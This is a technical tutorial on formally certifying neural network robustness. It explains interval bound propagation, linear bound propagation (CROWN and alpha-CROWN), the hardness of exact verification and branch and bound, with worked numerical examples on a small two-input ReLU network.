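# Formal verification of neural network robustness: bound propagation for images and text

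## What it means to certify a prediction

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. For a neural network, the property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) defines a neural network verifier as a program that proves whether the condition holds for every input in the set. Robustness is one such property. A classifier is robust at an input if small changes to that input do not change its prediction.

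Ordinary training does not produce robust networks. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained a standard image classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it misread 0.65% of the test images. When they used an algorithm to alter each pixel by up to a fifth of the range between black and white, with the changes chosen to cause mistakes, the error rate rose to 99.57%.

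A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a stated set alters the prediction. The changes may be shifts in pixel brightness or, for a text classifier, swaps of words or characters. Most verifiers that handle networks of useful size are based on bound propagation, which computes limits on each layer's values from the limits on the previous layer until it reaches the outputs.

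### The classifier and the specification

The simplest classifier to reason about is a stack of two alternating operations. The input x is a list of numbers; for an MNIST image it has 784 entries, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An affine layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then acts on each entry separately: it passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With two hidden layers the whole computation is

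h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

s = W₃h₂ + b₃

The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs the logits, one raw score per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Many classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so a proof about the prediction only needs to cover the network up to the logits. Convolutional layers, which most image networks use, are also affine, with most of their weights fixed at zero.

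The difficulty of verification comes from the ReLUs. If no ReLU input changes sign over a range of pixel values, the network is a single affine function of the pixels there, and the worst case is easy to compute. The slope of that function changes wherever a ReLU input changes sign.

For an image x₀ whose true class is y, the perturbation set contains every changed version that the certificate must cover. In the standard image case, these are all the images x in which no pixel differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than epsilon. They form a box centred on x₀, with one dimension per pixel. With 256 grey levels, even a small epsilon such as 0.1 leaves each pixel at least 26 possible levels, so the box contains more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ distinct images. That is too many to run through the network, although a computer can sometimes check every variant of a short text with few permitted substitutions.

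Write s(x, k) for the logit of class k on input x. The margin over a rival class j is s(x, y) − s(x, j), and the prediction is correct as long as the margin over every rival is positive. The specification, meaning the precise property to be proved, is therefore:

for every x in the perturbation set and every class j other than y, s(x, y) − s(x, j) > 0.

For ten digits this gives nine inequalities, each of which must hold over the whole box. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, restate the condition as a minimisation problem. They minimise the true class's margin over each rival across the set, and the network is robust at x₀ if all the minima are positive. Gowal and colleagues reverse the sign and maximise the rival's lead over the true class. Their general form, an upper limit on any linear function of the logits, also covers properties other than robustness.

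The unchanged image x₀ belongs to its own perturbation set, so no sound method can certify an image that the network misclassifies. The share of certified test images can therefore never exceed the clean accuracy, which is the share classified correctly without perturbation. The property is also local, so each new image needs its own proof, and so does the same image at a larger epsilon. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the annual verification competition, under which a single problem might consist of one digit classifier, one image, one epsilon and a time limit.

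### Attack and certificate

An attack is a search for one input in the perturbation set that breaks the specification. The usual attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the box and uses the gradient to move each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the classification loss. It then moves any pixel that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats. Restarting from several different points reduces the risk that the search fails because of a bad starting point.

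If PGD finds a misclassified image, anyone can confirm the error by running that image through the network. But PGD's failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small convolutional network and an image of an eight, at an epsilon of 0.1. They ran 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same box then found an image that the network classified as a two. PGD can miss such an image because it follows the gradient, which describes only the piece of the function around the current point. In a function with many bends, the downhill path from there can end in a shallow dip while a deeper one lies elsewhere.

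A certificate covers every point in the box, so no later attack can overturn it, provided the attack stays inside the perturbation set. This guarantee was the original attraction of certification, because many earlier defences were designed against particular attacks and stronger attacks then broke them.

The two methods approach the same number from opposite sides. Let m be the true smallest margin over the box. Any image that an attack tries has some margin U, and U cannot be smaller than m. A verifier that works by bounding computes a number L that cannot be larger than m. So

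L ≤ m ≤ U.

The specification holds if L is positive and fails if U is zero or negative. If L is zero or negative and U is positive, the result is still unknown.

Attacks and proofs also bound a network's robustness over a whole test set. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly over the entire perturbation set. Attack accuracy, the share still classified correctly after a particular attack, is an upper bound because the attack may have missed failures. Certified accuracy, the share with a proof of robustness, is a lower bound because some robust inputs may lack a proof. Papers often report these figures as error rates, the error under attack and the "verified error".

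The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy varies widely between networks. For one MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained with certification in mind, attack accuracy at an epsilon of 0.4 was 89.66% and certified accuracy was 85.12%. So between 8,512 and 8,966 of the 10,000 test images were robust, with 454 undecided. In the same comparison, a network by Xiao and colleagues had an attack accuracy of 92.05% and a certified accuracy of 80.68% at an epsilon of 0.3, a gap of more than eleven points.

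The hardest result to interpret comes from a network that Gowal and colleagues trained on adversarial images generated by PGD. At an epsilon of 0.4, its accuracy under attack was 94.48%, compared with 89.66% for the certifiable network. The paper prints a dash for its certified accuracy because the verifier found only trivial bounds within the time limit. The network's true robust accuracy could be 94% or far lower, and it may well be the more robust of the two. It would be a mistake to read the dash as zero or the attack accuracy as a guarantee.

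### Why verifiers approximate

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Neither quality is worth much alone, because a program can be sound by never certifying anything or complete by certifying everything. A method that computes the minimum margin m exactly is both sound and complete, while a method that computes only a lower limit L on m is sound but usually incomplete.

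Exact computation is possible in principle. Each ReLU is either active (its input is positive and passes through) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is affine and the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But a naive solver may have to split a network with n ReLUs into 2ⁿ such problems (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). The networks in that paper, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The smallest image network that Gowal and colleagues tested has 8,300 hidden units.

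Could some cleverer exact method avoid the explosion? Probably not in every case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which places it among a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general algorithm and for which most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes all the clauses true at once. The translation is short:

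- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x, which an affine layer can compute.
- A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU stops the result from rising above 1 when several terms are true.
- The output is the sum of all the clause values.

With n clauses, the output reaches n exactly when every clause is true. An exact verifier that quickly determines whether the network can ever output n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

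In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired two gaps in the original proof. The first is that a real network's inputs are not restricted to 0 and 1, and the device that Katz and colleagues added to keep them near those values does not exclude fractions. Setting every input to one half satisfies the device's constraint and makes every clause evaluate to 1, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. The second is that the proof set no limit on the size of the numbers in a counterexample. The result still holds, and Sälzer and Lange strengthened it by showing that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

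The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is in coNP and is no easier in the worst case. Choosing a smaller epsilon does not remove this difficulty for exact verification. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved hardness for two-layer networks with one output over any input set that contains an open region, however small. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer rather than the shape of the input set.

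These results concern the worst case, and a network that encodes a logic puzzle is unusual. But the hardness does not always depend on finely tuned weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, some networks stay hard to verify after independent random noise is added to every weight and bias. Soltanalian also states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. In practice, exact solvers finish on many moderately sized networks, and Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore a large share of the ReLUs.

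Verifiers usually avoid this difficulty by over-approximation. The exact set of logits that the perturbation set can produce has a complicated shape, so the verifier computes a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain it. If every point in the larger set satisfies the specification, so does every logit vector the network can produce from the perturbation set. The method is therefore still sound, and it can require far less computation. Gowal and colleagues put the least demanding version, interval arithmetic, at about two ordinary passes through the network.

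A verifier that uses the larger set is incomplete. It can fail to certify a robust network, because the set may contain points that violate the specification although no real input leads to them. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify any fixed fraction of the epsilon that an exact verifier would. Researchers therefore have to check for each network whether a bound that is fast to compute is good enough.

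### Proved, refuted, undecided

A verifier can return three verdicts. "Proved" means that the specification holds on the whole perturbation set. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, an input in the set that the network gets wrong. "Undecided" covers everything else, including timeouts. In that case the network may fail somewhere in the set, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it doesn't. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one leading tool, lists the tool's outputs as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

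The scoring of the 2026 competition suggests how the field weighs these outcomes. Ladner and colleagues report 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a correct refutation, none for an undecided case and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it, since checking a counterexample takes only a single run of the network.

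Certified accuracy counts undecided inputs as failures. Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per image, used a looser method when it timed out, and counted any image still undecided as attackable. For one small MNIST network, 3 of the 10,000 test images remained undecided at an epsilon of 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3, so the certified accuracy could be too low by at most 0.03, 0.18 and 0.58 percentage points, respectively.

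## Passing intervals through an image classifier

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute a lower limit on a classifier's margin. It gives every unit one interval, a lower and an upper limit on the unit's values over the perturbation set. Boetius and colleagues trace its rules to interval arithmetic, a much older technique from numerical computing. The intervals are often too wide, so IBP leaves many robust predictions uncertified. Even so, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best methods for training certifiable networks still rely on IBP.

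### The rules, layer by layer

The computation starts from the input box, which gives each pixel an interval of epsilon either side of its original value, cut off at 0 and 1.

An affine layer computes weighted sums. To bound one, write each incoming interval as a centre c and a radius r, which is half the interval's width. The actual value of input j is then cⱼ plus some deviation between −rⱼ and rⱼ. The weighted sum is largest when every deviation has its full size and the same sign as its weight, in which case input j adds |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ to output i. It is smallest when all those signs are reversed. For the whole layer this gives

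new centre = Wc + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The bias moves the centre and has no effect on the radius. The new limits are the centre minus the radius and the centre plus the radius. For a single affine layer these limits are exact, because some point in the incoming box produces each of them.

The rule for the activation function is simpler because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises. An input interval from l to u therefore becomes an output interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). The same rule works for any increasing function that acts on each unit separately, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, but the products and softmax in a transformer need their own rules. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, meaning that it is active for some values in the interval and inactive for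 others. For example, an interval from −0.3 to 1.3 becomes one from 0 to 1.3.

IBP alternates these two rules until it reaches the logits. The worst-case margin over a rival class is at least the lower bound of the true class's logit minus the upper bound of the rival's. If this difference is positive for every rival, IBP certifies the prediction. The method is sound because no step discards a possible value.

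A convolutional layer is affine, so it needs no new rule. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. The code applies the ordinary convolution to the centre of the interval, then applies it to the radius using the absolute values of the filter weights and no bias.

IBP takes only about as much computation as two forward passes because the centre-and-radius form needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer, one for the centre and one for the radius, where an ordinary forward pass needs one. The affine layers account for most of the computation, so the other steps add little. Boetius and colleagues write the affine rule in an equivalent way that computes the limits directly, but takes four matrix multiplications per layer. The lower limit combines positive weights with lower limits and negative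 weights with upper limits, and the upper limit does the reverse. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that the IBP recursion consists of affine maps and maxima with zero, much like a ReLU network's forward pass, so ordinary deep-learning software can run it.

Gowal and colleagues timed training on MNIST. For their small network, one epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP, which adds two bound passes to the usual forward pass. Training on images from a seven-step PGD attack took 8.5 seconds per epoch, and Wong and colleagues' certified method, which uses a more elaborate bound, took two minutes.

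### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how much IBP can lose. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true class has the logit 2h₁, and the only other class has the logit h₁ + h₂. At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, the logits are 3 and 2, and the margin is 1. Epsilon is 0.4, and the input intervals are not clipped to the range 0 to 1 because the inputs are not pixels.

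All four weights in the first layer are 1 or −1, so |W| contains only ones and both sums have a radius of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The remaining intervals follow from the rules:

| Quantity | Value at (1, 0.5) | Interval at epsilon 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| h₁ | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0 to 1.3 |
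| True logit, 2h₁ | 3 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| Rival logit, h₁ + h₂ | 2 | 0.7 to 3.6 |

Subtracting the rival's upper limit from the true class's lower limit gives 1.4 − 3.6 = −2.2. The result is negative, so IBP cannot certify the prediction.

The bound improves considerably if the last step directly bounds the difference between the two logits, which is what the specification concerns. This difference is also an affine function of the hidden units, 2h₁ − (h₁ + h₂) = h₁ − h₂, so applying the interval rule to it once gives 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6. Gowal and colleagues call this elision of the last layer. In a larger network, it means subtracting the rival class's row of the last weight matrix from the true class's row and bounding the result. The elided bound is never worse than the one obtained by bounding the logits separately, and it takes almost no extra computation. In their experiments on networks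 trained with IBP, elision brought a small but consistent improvement, especially for models with limited capacity.

The true minimum margin over the box is 0.2. When x₁ is larger than x₂, both ReLUs are active and the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, whose smallest value in the box is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. When x₁ is at most x₂, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.2 because both inputs are then at least 0.6. The prediction is therefore robust, but IBP returns "undecided" even with elision.

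The same calculation for a general epsilon shows how far each bound reaches:

| Method | Lower limit on the margin | Certifies epsilon below |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, logits bounded separately | 1 − 8ε | 0.125 |
| IBP with elision | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 |
| Exact minimum | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 |

At an epsilon of 0.5, the box contains the point (1, 0), where the two logits tie. For epsilon between 0.25 and 0.5, the prediction is robust, but IBP cannot prove it.

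### The dependency problem

The elided bound of −0.6 combines the lowest value of h₁ with the highest value of h₂. But h₁ is 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.6, and h₂ is 1.3 only when x₁ is 1.4, so no single input produces both values. The separate bound of −2.2 has a further contradiction, because it sets h₁ to 0.7 in the true logit and to 2.3 in the rival logit. Elision removes that contradiction, since h₁ appears only once in h₁ − h₂, but it cannot remove the conflict over x₁.

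This is the dependency problem. An interval gives a unit's limits but not which inputs produce them, so the next layer's bounds must cover every combination of values, including impossible ones. As the inputs range over their square, the pairs (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) fill a square rotated 45 degrees. IBP replaces it with the upright square that encloses it, which has twice the area. The bound of −0.6 comes from a corner of the upright square that the network never reaches.

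*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives a purely algebraic example. Let x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1, and add 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z. The x and y terms cancel, leaving 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3. Interval arithmetic bounds each expression before adding them, so the terms can't cancel and the result is the interval from −5 to 9.

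At an epsilon of 0.2, both ReLUs in the two-input network stay active throughout the box, so the margin is exactly 2x₂ and never falls below 0.6. IBP with elision still gives a lower bound of only 0.2. The ReLUs therefore don't cause this loss, although they are what makes exact verification hard. Linear bound propagation would be exact in this case because it keeps track of the dependence on the inputs.

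Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express the loss as a matter of when the absolute values are taken. While both ReLUs are active, the margin depends on the inputs through the product of two weight matrices:

(1, −1) × [1, 1; 1, −1] = (0, 2)

The input x₁ raises the margin through h₁ and lowers it by the same amount through h₂, so its total effect is zero. The true radius of the margin is therefore 0 × ε + 2 × ε = 2ε. IBP takes absolute values in each matrix before multiplying, so opposite signs never cancel:

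(1, 1) × [1, 1; 1, 1] = (2, 2)

That gives a radius of 4ε. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius. It is 0.5 here and would be 1 if the intervals were exact. As long as no ReLU changes state, the largest ε that IBP can certify is the true limit multiplied by the tightness, so in this network IBP can certify up to 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Mao and colleagues prove that interval bounds are exact for a linear network with one hidden layer if and only if, for each input and each output, all paths through the hidden units push the output in the same direction. Networks with only non-negative weights meet this condition but lose much of their ability to fit data. The condition is severe even when negative weights are allowed. If a network that meets it has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, its combined weight matrix has d² signs, of which at most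 2d − 1 can be chosen freely. With 500 inputs and outputs, that is 999 of 250,000 signs, so an ordinary network is unlikely to meet the condition.

### How the error grows with depth and width

Each layer makes the interval bounds looser. We can see this by stacking the first layer of the two-input network on itself, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. Apart from the biases, two such layers double each input, because (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The true radius therefore doubles every two layers, while the interval radius doubles every layer. After ten layers, the true radius is 32ε and the interval radius is 1,024ε.

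Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. A layer turns the box into a tilted shape, IBP encloses that shape in a new upright box, and the next layer tilts that larger box. Krukowski and colleagues analysed the effect for random orthogonal maps, which rotate and reflect a space without stretching it. With n units per layer, each layer multiplies the interval radius by about √(2n/π). The true range grows by that factor only at the first layer, because a sequence of orthogonal maps is equivalent to a single orthogonal map. With 100 units per layer the factor is about 8, so after five layers the true radius is about 8 times the input radius, while the interval radius is about 32,000 times the input radius.

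Wider layers make the intervals looser because more terms fail to cancel. The sum of d terms of similar size with random signs typically grows in proportion to √d, but the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to d. Mao and colleagues found that tightness therefore falls as 1/√d in a linear network with one hidden layer and random weights. With 500 hidden units it is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Depth loosens the intervals more, because the upper limit Mao and colleagues derived for tightness shrinks exponentially as layers are added. For six layers of random weights at that width, the limit implies intervals more than 5,000 times too wide. ReLUs help slightly, raising the tightness of a wide network with one hidden layer by a factor of about 1.4. Mao and colleagues also measured untrained convolutional networks and found that tightness fell polynomially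 with width and exponentially with depth.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how quickly the intervals widen in an untrained ReLU network. If each unit has n inputs, a layer multiplies the average width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. The factor of ½ is included because a ReLU halves the width of its input interval on average.

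The usual ways of choosing initial weights make this product large. They give the weights a size of roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs per unit, so that positive and negative terms offset each other and ordinary activations neither explode nor vanish. The sum that gives an interval's radius has no negative terms, so the radius grows by a factor proportional to √n. For Xavier initialisation, a common default, the factor is √n/4. A convolution with a 3 × 3 filter and 64 input channels has 576 inputs per unit, which gives a factor of 6, and four such layers widen the intervals about 1,300 times. For one fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs per unit, the factor is 45. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, widen the intervals further. Even if the layer leaves the average width unchanged, adding the two intervals doubles it.

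The width of an interval matters only relative to the margin and to the true range. Shi and colleagues proposed smaller initial weights that keep the average width steady from layer to layer, which makes training with interval bounds more stable. But Mao and colleagues point out that rescaling the weights does not change the tightness of the bounds. In a network without biases, scaling the weights down shrinks the margins and the intervals by the same factor, so IBP still cannot certify a prediction that it could not certify before.

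The calculations for random weights don't show whether ordinary training fixes the problem, but measurements on trained networks suggest that it does not. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using adversarial images from PGD. Its tightness was 0.001 when they trained at an epsilon of 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255, so the intervals were about 1,000 and 140 times too wide. These values apply to very small boxes, in which no ReLU changes state. On a smaller MNIST network, the same local measure stayed within a few per cent of the exact ratio at the epsilons tested, which is some reason to trust it. If the CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255 were truly robust up to that epsilon, or two grey levels, and affine over that whole range, IBP could certify it only up to about one five-hundredth of a grey level.

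Krukowski and colleagues bounded the class probabilities, rather than the logits, of convolutional networks with standard training. Even at moderate values of epsilon, IBP's intervals ran from 0 to 1, which gives no information. They chose points near the boundary between two classes, where few predictions are robust anyway, so the experiment is weak evidence about certified accuracy. However, a method that tracks linear dependence gave far narrower intervals on the same boxes, often close to the range of outputs from 1,000 random points in each box, which shows that IBP caused most of the excess width.

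None of these networks had been trained for interval bounds. When Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer architecture to minimise a loss computed from IBP bounds, its tightness rose to 0.803 at 2/255 and 0.977 at 8/255, although it classified fewer unperturbed images correctly. IBP is crude, but it is useful because networks can be trained to make its bounds tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

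## Tightening the bounds and splitting undecided cases

At an epsilon of 0.4, IBP could not certify the two-input network, although the network's margin never falls below 0.2. A verifier can close such a gap by computing a bound that tracks how the hidden units depend on the inputs, or by splitting the undecided problem into smaller cases and bounding each one. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best-performing tools in the annual competition combine both methods.

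### Two lines around each ReLU

Linear bound propagation bounds each unit with two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. Throughout the perturbation set, one function stays at or below the unit's value and the other at or above it. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), LeCates and Wu treat CROWN as the same analysis as DeepPoly, a method from another group.

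Affine layers need no approximation, because a weighted sum of linear functions is itself linear. Stable ReLUs need none either, since they are linear over the whole interval. But the graph of an unstable ReLU has a bend in it. If the input z can lie anywhere from l (negative) to u (positive), the method encloses the bend between two lines:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1

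The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u) and is the tightest linear upper bound at every point in the interval. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope that the verifier can adjust. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). This gap shrinks to zero as either l or u approaches zero, so relaxing a ReLU that is only just unstable loses little precision.

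CROWN bounds the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the arctangent in the same way, with lines fitted to each unit's interval. Fast-Lin, an earlier algorithm for ReLU networks, is a special case of CROWN. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* reports that choosing the lines separately for each unit certifies larger perturbations.

### Substituting back to the input

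To bound a margin from below, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden units, which incorporates the elision described earlier. It then replaces each unit with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative, so the result can't exceed the true margin. This result is a linear function of the ReLU inputs, which are affine functions of the previous layer. The verifier substitutes these functions, collects terms and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain.

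The last step, minimising a linear function over a box, is easy. Li and colleagues explain that each input with a positive coefficient takes its lower limit and each with a negative coefficient takes its upper limit.

In the two-input network at an epsilon of 0.4, the margin is h₁ − h₂. The first ReLU is active throughout the box, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The second has an input between −0.3 and 1.3 and a negative weight, so the verifier uses its upper line, 1.3(z + 0.3)/1.6 = 0.8125z + 0.24375. Substituting z = x₁ − x₂ gives

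margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.8125(x₁ − x₂) − 0.24375

= 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum lies at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, where the bound is 0.05. Because the bound is positive, the prediction is certified. IBP with elision gave −0.6 for the same box.

Most of the gain comes from x₁, which raises the margin through h₁ with weight 1 and lowers it through h₂ with weight 0.8125. Here the two effects largely cancel before the minimisation, whereas IBP takes the worst case of each separately. The remaining shortfall of 0.15 comes from the upper line, which gives 0.65 at the worst corner, where the second ReLU's input and true output are both 0.5.

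For ε up to 0.25, both ReLUs are stable and the linear bound equals the exact minimum, 1 − 2ε. Above 0.25, the bound is 1.25 − 3ε, which stays positive until ε reaches about 0.417. IBP with elision reached only 0.25, and the true limit is 0.5. The gap between the methods is larger for the ten-layer stack of active ReLUs from the previous section. Backward substitution multiplies the weight matrices together before taking absolute values, so it returns the true radius of 32ε, while interval propagation gave 1,024ε.

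The upper line requires limits l and u for every ReLU input, and in this small example the interval rule gives them exactly. In a deeper network, interval limits are loose, which makes more ReLUs unstable and widens the gaps between the lines. A full CROWN analysis therefore runs a separate backward pass for each hidden layer, treating that layer's units as outputs. With L layers of similar size, this takes about L passes of increasing length, so the work grows roughly with the square of the depth. Each pass also stores one linear function for every unit it bounds, whereas IBP stores only two numbers per unit.

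Luna, the C++ program that LeCates and Wu describe, saves work by running IBP first and then refining the limits only where IBP has left a ReLU unstable. Tighter limits would not change the relaxation of a stable ReLU, which depends only on the sign of the input. CROWN-IBP is a faster but less precise variant that skips the intermediate passes. It takes every l and u from IBP and runs a single backward pass from the output.

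### Optimising the lower slope

The example never used the lower line, because the only unstable unit counted against the margin. In most networks both lines matter, and the best lower slope depends on what the verifier is bounding. Here are lower bounds on three quantities in the same network and the same box, with the second ReLU's slope α set to three different values:

| Quantity | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 | True minimum |
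|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | 0 | −0.15 | −0.3 | 0 |
| h₂ − ½(x₁ − x₂) | −0.65 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

No single slope is best for all three. Standard CROWN fixes the slope by a rule of thumb, typically 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines. Here that rule picks 1, which is best for the third quantity and worst for the first. Linear bounds can also be looser than intervals. In the first row, a slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −0.3 on h₂, while IBP gives 0.

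A refinement called α-CROWN treats the slopes as parameters and searches for the values that give the tightest bound. LeCates and Wu describe a loop that starts from CROWN's own slopes. Each iteration runs the backward pass, computes the gradient of the bound with respect to every α, takes a step and moves any slope outside the range 0 to 1 back to the nearest endpoint. Luna keeps separate slopes for lower and upper bounds, since the best values can differ, and optimises the slopes behind the intermediate limits together with those behind the final bound. The search may not find the best combination, but it can safely stop at any point because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

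Optimising the bounds takes more computation, since twenty steps require at least twenty backward passes. The bounds and running time also depend on the implementation. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN, on the 2025 competition benchmarks that Luna supports. They found that Luna's bounds were comparable or tighter and that its overall running time was lower. They attribute the difference in the bounds partly to choices that the published algorithm leaves open.

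### The limit of treating ReLUs one at a time

α-CROWN cannot improve the example's margin bound of 0.05, because the lower slope does not affect it. The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph over the interval. A linear program can use the whole triangle at every unstable ReLU at once, and linear bound propagation with the same limits l and u can at best match its answer. For this network the program also returns 0.05, so more bound propagation with the same limits would not help.

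In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of verifiers, including linear bound propagation, relaxes each unit separately and so cannot do better than one optimal convex program. They then solved that program for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The optimal solutions did little to narrow the gap between what existing fast verifiers could prove and what PGD could break, so poorly chosen bounding lines were not the main cause of the gap for those networks.

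In the example, the triangle allows the second ReLU to output 0.65 at an input of 0.5, because that point is halfway between the two ends of the graph, (−0.3, 0) and (1.3, 1.3). Those ends come from the box corners (0.6, 0.9) and (1.4, 0.1), where x₁ + x₂ is 1.5, but the worst margin occurs at (0.6, 0.1), where x₁ + x₂ is 0.7. The relaxation therefore lets h₂ take a value based on the first two corners while h₁ takes its value at (0.6, 0.1).

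A constraint that covers both ReLU inputs rules this out:

h₂ ≤ 0.8125(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1875(x₁ + x₂) − 0.0375

The right-hand side is at least as large as h₂ at all four corners of the box. Since h₂ is a convex function of the inputs, the inequality holds throughout the box. With this constraint in place of the upper line, x₁ cancels and the margin is at least 1.625x₂ + 0.0375, which has a minimum of 0.2, the exact answer.

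Multi-neuron constraints of this kind recover margin that no single-unit relaxation can, but a practical verifier can use only a small selection of them. A layer with 1,000 unstable ReLUs has almost 500,000 pairs and even more groups of three or more, and the computation needed to describe a group exactly rises steeply with its size.

### Branch and bound

The other way around the barrier is to remove the bend. The verifier can consider an unstable ReLU's active and inactive states separately, and within each case that ReLU is linear. In the example it splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

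- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7 over the box.
- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or positive, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the margin is at least 0.2 overall. One split has replaced the approximate bound of 0.05 with the exact minimum. The same split works for any epsilon below 0.5:

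| Method | Lower limit at ε = 0.4 | Certifies epsilon below |
|---|---|---|
| IBP with elision | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | 0.05 | about 0.417 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0.2 | 0.5 |

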